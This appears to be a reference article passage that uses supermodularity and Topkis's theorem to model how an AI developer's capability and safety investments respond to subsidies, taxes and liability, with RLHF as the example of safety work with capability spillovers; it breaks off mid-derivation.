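# Complementarity between capability and safety investment within a single AI developer

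## Background: one developer, two investments, and the sign of a policy

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems invest in two kinds of work. Capability work improves the systems' performance, mostly through larger training runs and better training methods. Safety work lowers the chance that the systems cause serious harm. Researchers look for dangerous behaviour, train models to avoid it, and build tools to monitor models and stop those that misbehave. A government that fears a disaster will usually want more safety work and perhaps less capability work. But the developer decides how much of each to do, and it may change both when a policy changes what either one costs or earns. Its response is harder to predict when safety work also improves the product, as the best-known alignment technique does.

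### The developer's problem

Let c stand for capability effort, what a developer spends directly on making its systems more capable, and s for safety effort, what it spends on making them safe. Safety effort includes alignment work, which means training a system to act as its makers and users intend. The capability level K measures how capable the finished system is, whichever effort produced it. The developer picks c and s to make its payoff U as large as it can. A simple way to write the payoff is

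U = V(K, s) − L × R(K, s) − p_c × c − p_s × s

Here V is the commercial value of the system and R is risk, the chance of a disaster, which rises with K and falls with s. L is the developer's own loss if the disaster happens, and p_c and p_s are the unit prices of capability effort and safety effort.

L leaves out most of the harm, since a disaster would also hurt rivals, customers and people who never used the product. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing laboratories that each gain from moving faster but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. The gap between L and the total harm is the usual economic case for government action.

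Safety effort also affects V, because customers may pay for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider of a safer model can charge them more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has similarly said that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an interest in saying so, and Anthropic was more careful in the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, the company called the returns on its safety investments unclear there, though it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems.

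Capability and safety work draw on the same scarce inputs. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that safety research competes with model development for finite compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), money and skilled researchers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion of that went on serving customers, and by the outlet's estimate at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. The filing gives no figure for safety spending, according to The Indian Express. An Anthropic blog post said that in one sample week in July, safety research used 6% of the compute for AI research and development and 12% of the compute for AI-driven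 research and development.

A government can change this problem in several ways, and each has its own place in the formula.

| Policy | What it changes for the developer |
|---|---|
| Safety subsidy | lowers p_s, the price of safety effort |
| Capability tax | raises p_c, the price of capability effort |
| Safety floor | rules out every s below a legal minimum |
| Liability | raises L, because the developer must pay for more of the harm |
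| Compute price | moves p_c and p_s together, since both efforts use chips |

Versions of these levers are already under discussion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists several that resemble a floor. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research, and Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of the compute it had then secured to one alignment programme over four years. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop.

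A subsidy, a tax and a floor share a practical weakness because each needs someone to decide whether a piece of work counts as c or as s. Gan points out that outsiders can count chips, and that a cloud provider can tell training a model from running it for customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, partly because honest safety research can advance capability. Liability and the price of compute do not depend on this classification.

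### Comparative statics

In economics, *comparative statics* means comparing the decisions settled on before and after an outside condition changes, while ignoring the adjustment between them.

Suppose a developer chooses only its safety effort. Safety effort brings it a benefit of 10s − s², so that each further unit is worth less than the last, and costs p per unit. Its payoff is

U = 10s − s² − p × s

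The developer adds safety effort s until its marginal gain, 10 − 2s, equals the price p, so s = (10 − p)/2. It chooses 3 units at a price of 4, and 4 units if a subsidy lowers the price to 2.

The size of that response, one extra unit, depends on the invented term s². With 2s² in its place, the same price cut would add only half a unit. The direction does not depend on the invented benefit at all. Replace 10s − s² with any benefit B(s) at all, and let s₁ be the best choice at a price p₁ and s₂ the best choice at a lower price p₂. Since s₁ is best at the first price, B(s₁) − p₁s₁ is at least as large as B(s₂) − p₁s₂. Since s₂ is best at the lower price, B(s₂) − p₂s₂ is at least as large as B(s₁) − p₂s₁. Adding the two inequalities cancels B and leaves

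(p₁ − p₂) × (s₂ − s₁) ≥ 0

The price fell, so p₁ − p₂ is positive and s₂ cannot be smaller than s₁. Even without knowing the form of B, a regulator knows that the subsidy will not reduce safety effort.

Knowing the direction of a policy's effect is very useful in AI policy because the sizes of effects are so poorly known. Gan's race model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe during the period of fastest AI progress, a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then repeats the exercise at 25%. Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. Any effect that such a model computes in percentage points depends on the guess, but the direction of the effect may hold even if the guess is wrong.

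Getting the direction of a subsidy's effect wrong is also worse than overestimating its size. A subsidy that works less well than hoped wastes some money, but one that raises risk adds to the harm the government was trying to prevent. Even if the sign is known to be right, the subsidy may not be worth what it costs.

The reasoning is harder with two choices. Making safety effort s cheaper increases it, which may raise or lower the return on the next unit of capability effort c, so c can rise or fall. Economists can determine the direction of both changes when the payoff is *supermodular*, which roughly means that increasing one choice never reduces the return on increasing the other.

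### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is alignment work that also changed the products AI companies could sell. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, and after that stage alone it continues a prompt even when the user wants an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then runs on into Florida politics, an online gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an open model trained with RLHF and other fine-tuning, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Because of the other fine-tuning, the difference cannot be attributed entirely to RLHF.

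Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI's alignment team applied to GPT-3, the company's large model of the time. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The rest of the method has three steps:

1. **Human comparisons.** Contractors see several answers to the same prompt and rank them. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.
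2. **A reward model.** A second network learns to predict which answer a person would prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability: the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores.

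A developer can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did so roughly every week at Anthropic and skipped the stage of imitating written examples. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, training too hard on its scores leads the language model to give answers that score well but are not good. Developers therefore add penalties that keep the language model close to where it started.

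RLHF counts as alignment work because it corrects a training objective that Ouyang and colleagues call misaligned. They point out that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, they asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and to mark the more harmful reply.

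The same training made chat products usable. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They were judging answers to the kind of prompts OpenAI's customers send, so the result does not show that the smaller model knew more. But much of a chatbot's commercial appeal depends on whether people like its answers. Lambert credits RLHF with making the success of ChatGPT possible, and Bai and colleagues saw little reason to deploy a model that had not gone through alignment training. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and attributes only a small gain in capability to it.

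A developer's spending on RLHF is meant to improve safety, but some of it also improves the product. Even a company with no interest in safety would find the helpfulness comparisons worth buying.

An *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses when its developer aligns it, and an *alignment bonus* is the capability it gains. Neither term refers to a government tax on capability. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI use "tax" for the lower scores their models got on some public language tests after RLHF, and *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the word in the same way. Bai and colleagues use both terms because their small models lost performance and their large ones gained it. Paul Christiano has a broader term, the "safety tax", which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) define in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* as the marginal cost of deploying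 an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. Whether a developer records a tax or a bonus can depend on the measure. The OpenAI models scored lower on reading tests after RLHF but handled users' prompts better.

### Race models

The developer described so far has no rivals. Economists and political scientists who study competition between AI developers usually write a formal race model, which specifies the players, their possible choices, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

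Many of these models need a rule for who wins, and a common one is the contest formula: a developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. If performance is the capability level K, then developer i wins with probability

q_i = K_i / (K_1 + K_2 + … + K_n)

Two developers with capability levels of 3 and 1 win with probabilities of 75% and 25%. If the laggard catches up to 3, each has an even chance. Against a rival at 1, more capability raises a developer's probability of winning at a rate of 0.25 per unit of K if the developer is also at 1, but only 0.06 if it is at 3.

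Jensen and colleagues build their payoff on this formula. A developer receives a prize of 1 if it wins without a disaster, incurs a cost if a disaster happens, and pays for the compute it buys. Other models change the details. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the chance of winning an S-shaped function of the size of the leader's advantage, and uncertainty about the technology flattens the curve.

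Many race models treat safety and performance as competing for resources. Gan has each laboratory divide its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, in shares that add up to one (45%, 50% and 5% in the baseline), so any extra compute for safety must come from another use. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a country that races accepts less safety in return for more speed. In each round of the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that plays Safe moves forward by 1.0, while a company that plays Unsafe moves forward by 1.5 but has a higher chance of losing everything it has earned.

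The assumption has a sound basis, since capability and safety work draw on the same pool of chips, but it is not universal. Jensen and colleagues include a trade-off parameter that can be negative, and they give self-driving cars as an example of a product that few people would buy unless it were both capable and safe. Gan's paper on compute allocation also considers cases in which safety work advances capability. This can happen even when the two compete for chips. A chip used for RLHF is unavailable for a larger training run, but it may still improve the model.

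### The question

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), poses a puzzle in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns of it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy may be just as risky as before. This outcome makes sense only if developers respond to easier alignment by changing something else.

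RLHF adds a complication, since the safety work may itself raise capability. The simplest way to write this is K = c + γs, where γ, the capability spillover, is the capability gained from one unit of safety effort. An alignment bonus makes γ positive and an alignment tax makes it negative. Now let a government subsidise safety, and let Δs and Δc be the changes in the two efforts that follow. For small changes,

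change in risk ≈ R_s × Δs + R_K × (Δc + γ × Δs)

where R_s, the effect on risk of one more unit of safety effort at a given capability level, is negative, and R_K, the effect of one more unit of capability, is positive. With a positive γ, any increase in safety effort lowers risk through the first term and raises it through the second, while capability effort may move in either direction. Can anyone still say which way the policy moves risk without measuring every term in that sum?

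## Supermodularity on a product lattice: what the condition requires

Supermodularity can determine the signs of Δs and Δc without any measurement of the payoff. The condition compares payoffs at higher and lower choices, so it requires a rule for which of two choices is higher.

### Ordering the choices

A developer chooses a pair of numbers (c, s), where c is capability effort and s is safety effort. The pair (2, 3) is higher than (1, 3) because it has more capability effort and the same safety effort. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unranked because each is higher in one component. An order that may leave some choices unranked against each other is a *partial order*. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, lists the three properties it must have. Every choice is at least as high as itself. Two different choices cannot each be at least as high as the other. If x is at least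 as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.

The *join* of two choices x and y, written x ∨ y, is the lowest choice that is at least as high as both. Their *meet*, x ∧ y, is the highest choice that is no higher than either. A *lattice* is an ordered set that contains the join and the meet of any two of its members. In a *product lattice* of choice vectors, the join and the meet are the component-by-component maximum and minimum. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unranked, but their join is (1, 1) and their meet is (0, 0).

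A developer chooses from a product lattice whenever it can combine any available level of c with any available level of s. The levels may be continuous or few. For example, three sizes of training run and two sizes of safety team give a product lattice with six members. Some sets of linked choices are also lattices. If a rule requires safety effort to be at least a tenth of capability effort, the join and meet of any two choices that obey the rule also obey it. Yildiz's *Supermodularity*, a set of slides based on lectures by the economist Paul Milgrom, describes the lattice requirement as complementarity in the constraints, meaning that doing one activity must at least not prevent the other. A fixed budget can violate it, since a developer that can afford (1, 0) or (0, 1) may be unable to afford (1, 1).

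### The condition and its tests

A payoff U is *supermodular* if, for any two feasible choices x and y,

U(x ∨ y) + U(x ∧ y) ≥ U(x) + U(y)

If x is already at least as high as y, the join is x and the meet is y, so the two sides are equal and the condition has no content. It matters only for unranked pairs. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it becomes

U(1, 1) + U(0, 0) ≥ U(1, 0) + U(0, 1)

and moving two terms across gives

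U(1, 1) − U(0, 1) ≥ U(1, 0) − U(0, 0)

The left side is the developer's gain from capability effort when it also makes safety effort, and the right side is its gain from capability effort alone. Rearranging the terms gives the same statement about safety effort, so complementarity is always symmetric. If safety effort adds 2 to the return on capability effort, then capability effort adds exactly 2 to the return on safety effort.

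The quickest test on a grid is the *cross-difference*,

D = U(1, 1) + U(0, 0) − U(1, 0) − U(0, 1)

which is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero if neither effort affects the return on the other. When each effort has more than two levels, an analyst computes D for every small square of neighbouring levels. The cross-difference of a larger rectangle is the sum of those of the squares inside it, so if no small square has a negative D, no rectangle does.

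When U is smooth, the test on squares reduces to a non-negative cross-partial, U_cs ≥ 0, at every feasible choice. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, credit this test to Donald Topkis, who developed the theory of supermodular optimisation in the 1970s. They add that it doesn't restrict how U curves in c alone or in s alone. Capability effort may have increasing returns, for instance, which many textbook methods cannot handle. With more than two kinds of effort, it is enough to check each pair while holding the others fixed, as Yildiz proves.

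In the developer's payoff, U = V − L × R − p_c × c − p_s × s, each price term contains only one effort, so neither contributes to the cross-partial. Whether c and s are complements therefore depends on the commercial value V and the expected loss L × R, and a tax or subsidy per unit of effort cannot make them complements or stop them from being complements.

### Topkis's theorem

Let t be a number describing the policy, such as a subsidy per unit of safety effort, and write the payoff as U(x, t), where x is the pair (c, s). Topkis's theorem has three requirements:

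1. The feasible set is a lattice, and the policy does not change it.
2. U is supermodular in the developer's own choices, c and s, at each value of t.
3. U has *increasing differences* in choices and parameter. A higher t never lowers the gain from moving to a higher choice.

If all of them hold, a rise in t never lowers the best choice in any component. Neither c nor s falls.

A subsidy of t per unit of safety investment s adds t × s to the payoff. This raises the return on s and does not change the return on capability investment c, which is enough for increasing differences between (c, s) and t. Liability need not satisfy this condition, because a developer that must pay for more of the harm may gain more from safety effort and less from capability effort.

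For the proof, let x be the best choice at t and x′ the best choice at a higher value t′. Then four statements hold.

- U(x ∨ x′, t′) − U(x′, t′) is at most zero, because x′ is best at t′ and the developer could have chosen the join.
- U(x ∨ x′, t) − U(x′, t) is no larger. The step up from x′ to the join is the same, and by increasing differences it gains no more at the lower parameter.
- U(x, t) − U(x ∧ x′, t) is no larger still. This is the supermodular inequality with two terms moved across.
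- The same quantity, U(x, t) − U(x ∧ x′, t), is at least zero, because x is best at t and the developer could have chosen the meet.

The first of these three quantities is at most zero, none is larger than the one before it, and the last is at least zero, so all three are zero. The join therefore does as well as x′ at t′, and the meet does as well as x at t. If the developer has a single best choice at each value of t, the join must equal x′, so x′ is at least as high as x in both components.

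The own-choice requirement is needed for the step from the second quantity to the third. With only one kind of effort, that step holds automatically, because any two numbers can be ranked and the join and the meet are just the larger and the smaller of them. A subsidy therefore never lowers safety effort when a developer chooses nothing else. With a second choice, x and x′ may be unranked, and only supermodularity then rules out one effort rising while the other falls.

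If several choices are equally good, the theorem implies that neither the highest nor the lowest best choice falls as t rises. Both exist under mild continuity conditions. An indifferent developer could still move from a high choice to a lower one that is equally good.

The older method differentiates the conditions for an optimum. According to Sarver, it requires, among other things, a smooth, strictly concave payoff and a solution away from the edge of the feasible set. He objects that concavity can require unrealistic assumptions about demand that are irrelevant to the direction of the response. The lattice method also works when the payoff jumps because a firm pays a fixed cost only if it operates. AI development has many such jumps, because decisions such as whether to build a data centre are all-or-nothing.

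### Two subsidies

Suppose each effort is either absent (0) or present (1). The table gives a developer's payoffs in two invented cases, each before and after a subsidy that it receives only when s = 1.

| Choice (c, s) | Case A, no subsidy | Case A, subsidy of 1.5 | Case B, no subsidy | Case B, subsidy of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| (1, 0) | **3** | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | **3.5** | −1 | 0 |
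| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | **0.5** |

In case A the cross-difference is 1.5 + 0 − 3 − 2 = −3.5, so the efforts are substitutes. Capability effort raises the developer's payoff by 3 if it makes no safety effort but lowers it by 0.5 if s = 1, perhaps because one small group of engineers has to do both jobs. The developer chooses (1, 0) before the subsidy and (0, 1) after it, so it stops making capability effort even though the government has not changed the price of that effort.

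The best choices, (1, 0) without the subsidy and (0, 1) with it, are unranked, and the proof fails at the step that needs supermodularity. Their join, (1, 1), has a lower payoff than (0, 1) under the subsidy, and their meet, (0, 0), has a lower payoff than (1, 0) without it. A larger subsidy does not restore capability effort, because the subsidy is the same at (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the developer always prefers (0, 1) by half a unit.

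In case B the cross-difference is −0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 1.5, so the efforts are complements. Either effort alone loses 1, while both together lose 0.5. A developer might be in this position if customers will buy only a product that is both capable and safe. Without a subsidy it makes neither effort. If the government pays it 1 for safety effort, it makes both, so a subsidy for safety alone also raises capability effort. Any subsidy above 0.5 has the same effect.

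Topkis's theorem covers case B but not case A, though a regulator could easily prefer the outcome in case A. Supermodularity lets the regulator predict that both efforts will rise, but not whether this will lower risk.

The theorem also assumes that one decision-maker picks both efforts. In a large company, a head of research may control c and a head of safety s. Milgrom and Roberts study a firm in which several managers share the same payoff but each controls only some of the decisions. If the payoff is supermodular and the managers' game has a single equilibrium, their uncoordinated decisions lead to the firm's optimum. If there are several equilibria, the managers can settle on one that is worse for the firm. For example, if the subsidy in case B is only 0.8, the payoff is 0.3 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). But starting from (0, 0), the head of research would lose 1 by moving alone and the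 head of safety would lose 0.2, so the company might make neither effort even though making both would be better.

### Games in which each developer picks several things

Race models add a second kind of complementarity, between rival developers. Their choices are *strategic complements* if an increase in one developer's choice makes the others want to increase theirs. Formally, rivals' choices take the place of the policy t, and each developer's payoff must have increasing differences in its own choices and its rivals' choices.

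For a supermodular game, Milgrom and Roberts require complementarity between players' choices and, separately, that each player's payoff be supermodular in that player's own choices. *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey by Vives and Vravosinos (2024), also lists these as distinct conditions. The own-choice condition holds automatically when each player has a single decision. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, for example, a company only picks Safe or Unsafe in each round, so a modeller would need to check only the complementarity between companies. A modeller who lets each developer pick both c and s has to check both conditions.

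Case A shows why. Suppose developer 1 has the unsubsidised payoffs from that column, and developer 2 decides whether to launch a competing product (r = 1) or not (r = 0). A launch makes customers compare the two products on safety, which adds 1.5 to developer 1's payoff if it makes safety effort. Developer 2 gains 0.5 from launching if developer 1 makes capability effort, because that effort opens up the market, and loses 0.5 otherwise. Every interaction between one developer's choices and the other's is positive or zero, so increasing differences hold for both.

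If developer 2 stays out, developer 1 chooses (1, 0). Developer 2 then wants to launch. Once it launches, developer 1 switches to (0, 1), for the same reason as under the subsidy. Developer 2 then wants to withdraw, and developer 1 goes back to (1, 0). The game therefore has no equilibrium unless the developers randomise.

Milgrom and Roberts prove that a supermodular game always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. The cycling example is not supermodular because it fails the own-choice condition. The proof needs each player's largest and smallest best responses not to fall as rivals choose higher actions, and Tarski's fixed-point theorem then implies that an equilibrium exists. Positive effects between players do not guarantee that best responses behave this way, because a rival's higher action may strengthen one of a developer's efforts and the stronger effort may crowd out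 another.

The same condition supports predictions about policy in a race. If each payoff also has increasing differences in the player's own choices and a parameter, then the highest and lowest equilibria of a supermodular game do not fall as the parameter rises. A modeller could use this result to predict the direction of the effect of a safety subsidy paid to every laboratory. If a laboratory's payoff is not supermodular in its own choices, the prediction can fail for that laboratory even if its rivals' choices are held fixed.

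### Sufficient or necessary?

Topkis's conditions are sufficient. How much an analyst loses when supermodularity fails depends on which changes the prediction has to survive.

With two levels of each effort and arbitrary prices, the condition is also necessary. If no change in the prices of c and s ever moves the two efforts in opposite directions, D cannot be negative. To see why, suppose a grid has a negative cross-difference D. Then some pair of prices gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same payoff and gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) each a payoff |D|/2 higher. In case A, these prices are 1.25 for capability effort and 0.25 for safety effort, and the payoffs are 1.75 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zero for the other two choices. If capability effort then becomes very slightly cheaper, the developer prefers (1, 0). If a subsidy then lowers the price of safety effort by slightly more than that, the developer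 switches to (0, 1), so s rises and c falls.

On a larger grid, the same argument applies to any four choices that form a rectangle, provided that the developer might be restricted to those four. If it can always choose from the whole grid, supermodularity can fail on some rectangles without harm. Suppose a developer can do no training run (c = 0), a half-size one (c = 1) or a full one (c = 2). The half-size run costs money and produces nothing customers will buy.

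| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| s = 1 | 0 | −15 | 10 |

The cross-difference between the first two columns is −15 + 0 + 10 − 0 = −5, so U is not supermodular. But no unit price or subsidy can lead the developer to choose the half-size run, because its price is always halfway between the prices of doing nothing and doing the full run, and its payoff is always below the average of theirs. The developer in effect chooses among the four corner cells, whose cross-difference is 10, so a safety subsidy can never lower c. *Comparative Statics With Linear Objectives* (Dziewulski and Quah) uses a generalised version of supermodularity to characterise in general the production functions whose inputs are complements in this sense.

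Some predictions need only a weaker condition. Milgrom and Chris Shannon showed in 1994 that much of the theory survives with *quasisupermodularity*, which depends only on how payoffs rank, not on their sizes. Roughly, if raising one effort increases the payoff when the other effort is low, it must also do so when the other is high. A payoff of 1 at (0, 0), 4 at (1, 0), 4 at (0, 1) and 5 at (1, 1) meets this condition even though its cross-difference is −2. Chambers and Echenique point out that some quasisupermodular preferences cannot be represented by any supermodular payoff function, so the weaker condition covers more cases. *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) restates Milgrom and Shannon's result that, for a fixed payoff function, quasisupermodularity is necessary and sufficient for the best choice to move up whenever the feasible set does.

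A payoff can stop being quasisupermodular when the government adds a tax or subsidy. If the developer in that example must pay 2 for each effort, its payoff becomes 1 with neither effort, 2 with either alone and 1 with both. Either effort alone is now better than both, so a small subsidy to one displaces the other. A supermodular payoff stays supermodular under any per-unit charge, which is a good reason to require this stronger condition when studying prices.

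A regulator, however, may only want to compare outcomes with and without a policy, and may not need the response to every price. Amir and Rietzke show that the two payoffs in such a comparison need not be quasisupermodular, as long as some payoff "between" them is. In one of their examples, a polluting firm chooses its output and its research spending. If its untaxed payoff is quasisupermodular, the firm chooses more of both under a research subsidy than under a pollution tax, whatever the shape of either policy.

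Their result carries over to a levy on the capability level K = c + γs when the spillover γ is positive. Suppose the levy rises ever more steeply with K. Raising either effort then raises the marginal levy on the other, so the payoff with the levy may not be supermodular. But if c and s are complements without the levy, neither is higher with the levy than without it. This follows because the levy rises with each effort and the payoff without it is supermodular, as the theorem requires. The prediction covers introducing the levy, but not increasing one already in place.

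Firms' responses can have a predictable direction even when the own-choice condition fails. Vives and Vravosinos study pricing by firms that each sell several products, where demand follows the logit formula, a standard rule for splitting customters between competing products. They report that each firm's payoff is not supermodular in its own prices, even after taking logarithms, but that every firm still raises its prices when rivals raise theirs. So a negative cross-difference in a developer's payoff removes the guarantee of a definite sign, but does not establish that the sign is ambiguous. Establishing that requires two cases, both consistent with what is known about the developer, in which the policy's effect has different signs.

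### Reversing the order

With only two efforts, substitutes are as predictable as complements, because Topkis's theorem does not require a higher number to mean more effort. Let n = −s stand for safety effort left undone. If more safety effort lowers the return on capability effort, then more safety left undone raises it, so c and n are complements. A safety subsidy makes n less attractive and does not directly change the return on c. By the theorem, n and c both fall or stay the same, so safety effort does not fall and capability effort does not rise.

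Knowing the sign of the cross-difference is therefore enough to conclude that no subsidy to safety effort will raise capability effort in case A, where the sign is negative, or lower it in case B, where the sign is positive. The direction of the response is ambiguous when the sign is unknown or differs between low and high levels of effort.

Reversal also changes the condition on the policy. For its effects on c and s to have guaranteed signs, the policy must not push the two efforts in opposite directions if they are complements, or in the same direction if they are substitutes. A fall in the price of compute lowers both p_c and p_s, so the signs of its effects are no longer guaranteed when c and s are substitutes.

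Economists have for decades made games supermodular by reversing the order of one player's choices. In a duopoly where two firms choose how much to produce, more output by one usually makes the other want to produce less, and reversing the order of one firm's output makes the game supermodular. Milgrom and Roberts do the same for two oil companies with neighbouring tracts, each of which would rather wait and learn from the other's well. They also show that supermodularity can depend on how the analyst defines a strategy. Their arms race model is supermodular when each country's strategy is its stock of weapons in each period, but not when it is the amount the country invests in each period.

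Order reversal fails in the output game with three firms. If the order on one firm's output is reversed, that output becomes complementary to the other two, but those two remain substitutes for each other. If the order on a second firm's output is also reversed, the two reversed outputs become substitutes again. Vives and Vravosinos therefore restrict the method to two players.

The same arithmetic applies to three kinds of effort within one developer. Suppose each pair of complements has sign + and each pair of substitutes has sign −. Reversing the order of one kind of effort flips the signs of the two pairs that include it, so the product of the three signs doesn't change. That product is positive when all three pairs are complements, so if it starts out negative, no reversals can make every pair complements.

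Safety effort includes several activities, and splitting it into two can produce this pattern. Suppose a developer chooses capability work c, RLHF h, and containment m, which means monitoring a deployed model and restricting what it can do so that it causes little harm even if it misbehaves. The following signs are plausible.

- Capability work and RLHF are complements. Only the larger models of Bai and colleagues gained performance from it, so a bigger training run may raise the return on RLHF.
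- Capability work and containment are complements. A more capable model could do more damage, so containing it is worth more, and good containment makes it less dangerous to release such a model.
- RLHF and containment are substitutes. A model that rarely misbehaves has less need of a guard.

Nobody has measured these signs for an actual developer, and the first is an inference from test scores to payoffs. Their product, + × + × −, is negative. A subsidy for RLHF then has opposing effects on capability work. More RLHF raises the return on capability work, but it also leads the developer to cut containment, which lowers that return.

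A simple payoff shows that either effect can win. Let each activity have some fixed initial return and a diminishing-returns term of −½ times its square. Add αch + βcm − δhm for the interactions between activities, with α, β and δ all positive, and a subsidy of t per unit of h. Provided that the payoff has a single peak and the developer does some of all three activities, solving the three conditions for the best choice gives

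change in c per unit of t = (α − βδ) / (1 − α² − β² − δ² + 2αβδ)

The denominator is positive whenever the payoff has a single peak, so the sign depends on α − βδ. Here α measures how strongly RLHF directly encourages capability work, and βδ measures how strongly it discourages that work by displacing containment. RLHF displaces containment at strength δ, and the loss of containment discourages capability work at strength β.

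When β and δ are both 0.5, each unit of subsidy raises capability work by about 0.28 if α is 0.4, but lowers it by about 0.09 if α is 0.2. All three interactions have the same signs in both cases, so a regulator who knew only those signs could not tell whether a subsidy for RLHF would raise or lower capability work.

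## Capability spillovers are not the same as complementarity

In the example with three activities, capability work and RLHF had a plus sign because a bigger training run may raise the return on RLHF. Whether the two are complements depends on how safety work changes the gain from further capability work. People more often call them complements because RLHF makes models better, but that shows only that safety work adds capability.

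The developer's capability level is K = F(c, s), where c is capability effort and s is safety effort. If safety work raises capability, then the first derivative F_s, the capability gained from one more unit of safety effort, is positive. In the simple form K = c + γs, F_s equals the spillover γ. If the two efforts are complements, then U_cs, the cross-partial of the developer's payoff, is positive.

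A spillover can exist without complementarity. Suppose capability K is worth 10√K to the developer, each unit of capability effort adds one unit of capability, and each unit of safety effort adds half a unit. With four units of capability effort and no safety effort, a fifth unit of capability effort is worth 10√5 − 10√4, or 2.36. With ten units of safety effort, K starts at 9, and the fifth unit is worth 10√10 − 10√9, or 1.62. Safety effort more than doubles capability in this example, but it lowers the value of further capability effort.

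The everyday sense of "complement" makes it easy to confuse spillovers with complementarity. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how firms organise themselves, describes complementarity as a "beneficial interplay" in which doing more of one thing raises the returns from doing more of the other. The definition of complementarity includes only the effect on returns, not whether the interplay is beneficial. Game theorists already distinguish the two ideas. Vives and Vravosinos say a game has positive spillovers if each player's payoff rises with the other players' actions. In a supermodular game, positive spillovers imply that the highest equilibrium is the best one for every player, but the definition of supermodularity does not require them.

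A negative spillover can also be mistaken for substitutability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), remarks that people often view safety and capability investments as substitutes, and connects this view to the alignment tax. But an alignment tax is a negative F_s, which does not make the efforts substitutes. A fixed budget does not make them substitutes either. Firms divide such a budget between speed and safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026).

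### Three terms in the cross-partial

The derivations that follow are this reference's own, except where they name a source. Put F(c, s) in place of K in the developer's payoff, and let the commercial value V depend on capability alone:

U = V(F(c, s)) − L × R(F(c, s), s) − p_c × c − p_s × s

One more unit of capability effort changes this by

U_c = V′ × F_c − L × R_K × F_c − p_c

where V′ is the value of one more unit of capability, F_c is the capability gained from one more unit of capability effort, and R_K is the risk added by one more unit of capability. Differentiating again, this time with respect to s, gives

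U_cs = V″ × F_c × F_s + V′ × F_cs + A

A = −L × (R_KK × F_c × F_s + R_K × F_cs + R_Ks × F_c)

The *curvature term*, V″ × F_c × F_s, arises because safety effort raises K by F_s, and a higher K changes the value of the next unit of capability at rate V″. The *interaction term*, V′ × F_cs, applies when safety effort makes capability effort more or less productive. The *accident term*, A, measures how safety effort changes the expected losses from additional capability effort.

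Outside the accident term, F_s appears only once, multiplied by V″. The existence of a spillover, or even its size, therefore does not determine whether the efforts are complements.

### The pure spillover

With K = c + γs, each unit of capability effort adds one unit of capability however much safety effort the developer makes. So F_c = 1, F_s = γ and F_cs = 0. Leaving accident losses aside for the moment, the cross-partial is

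U_cs = γ × V″

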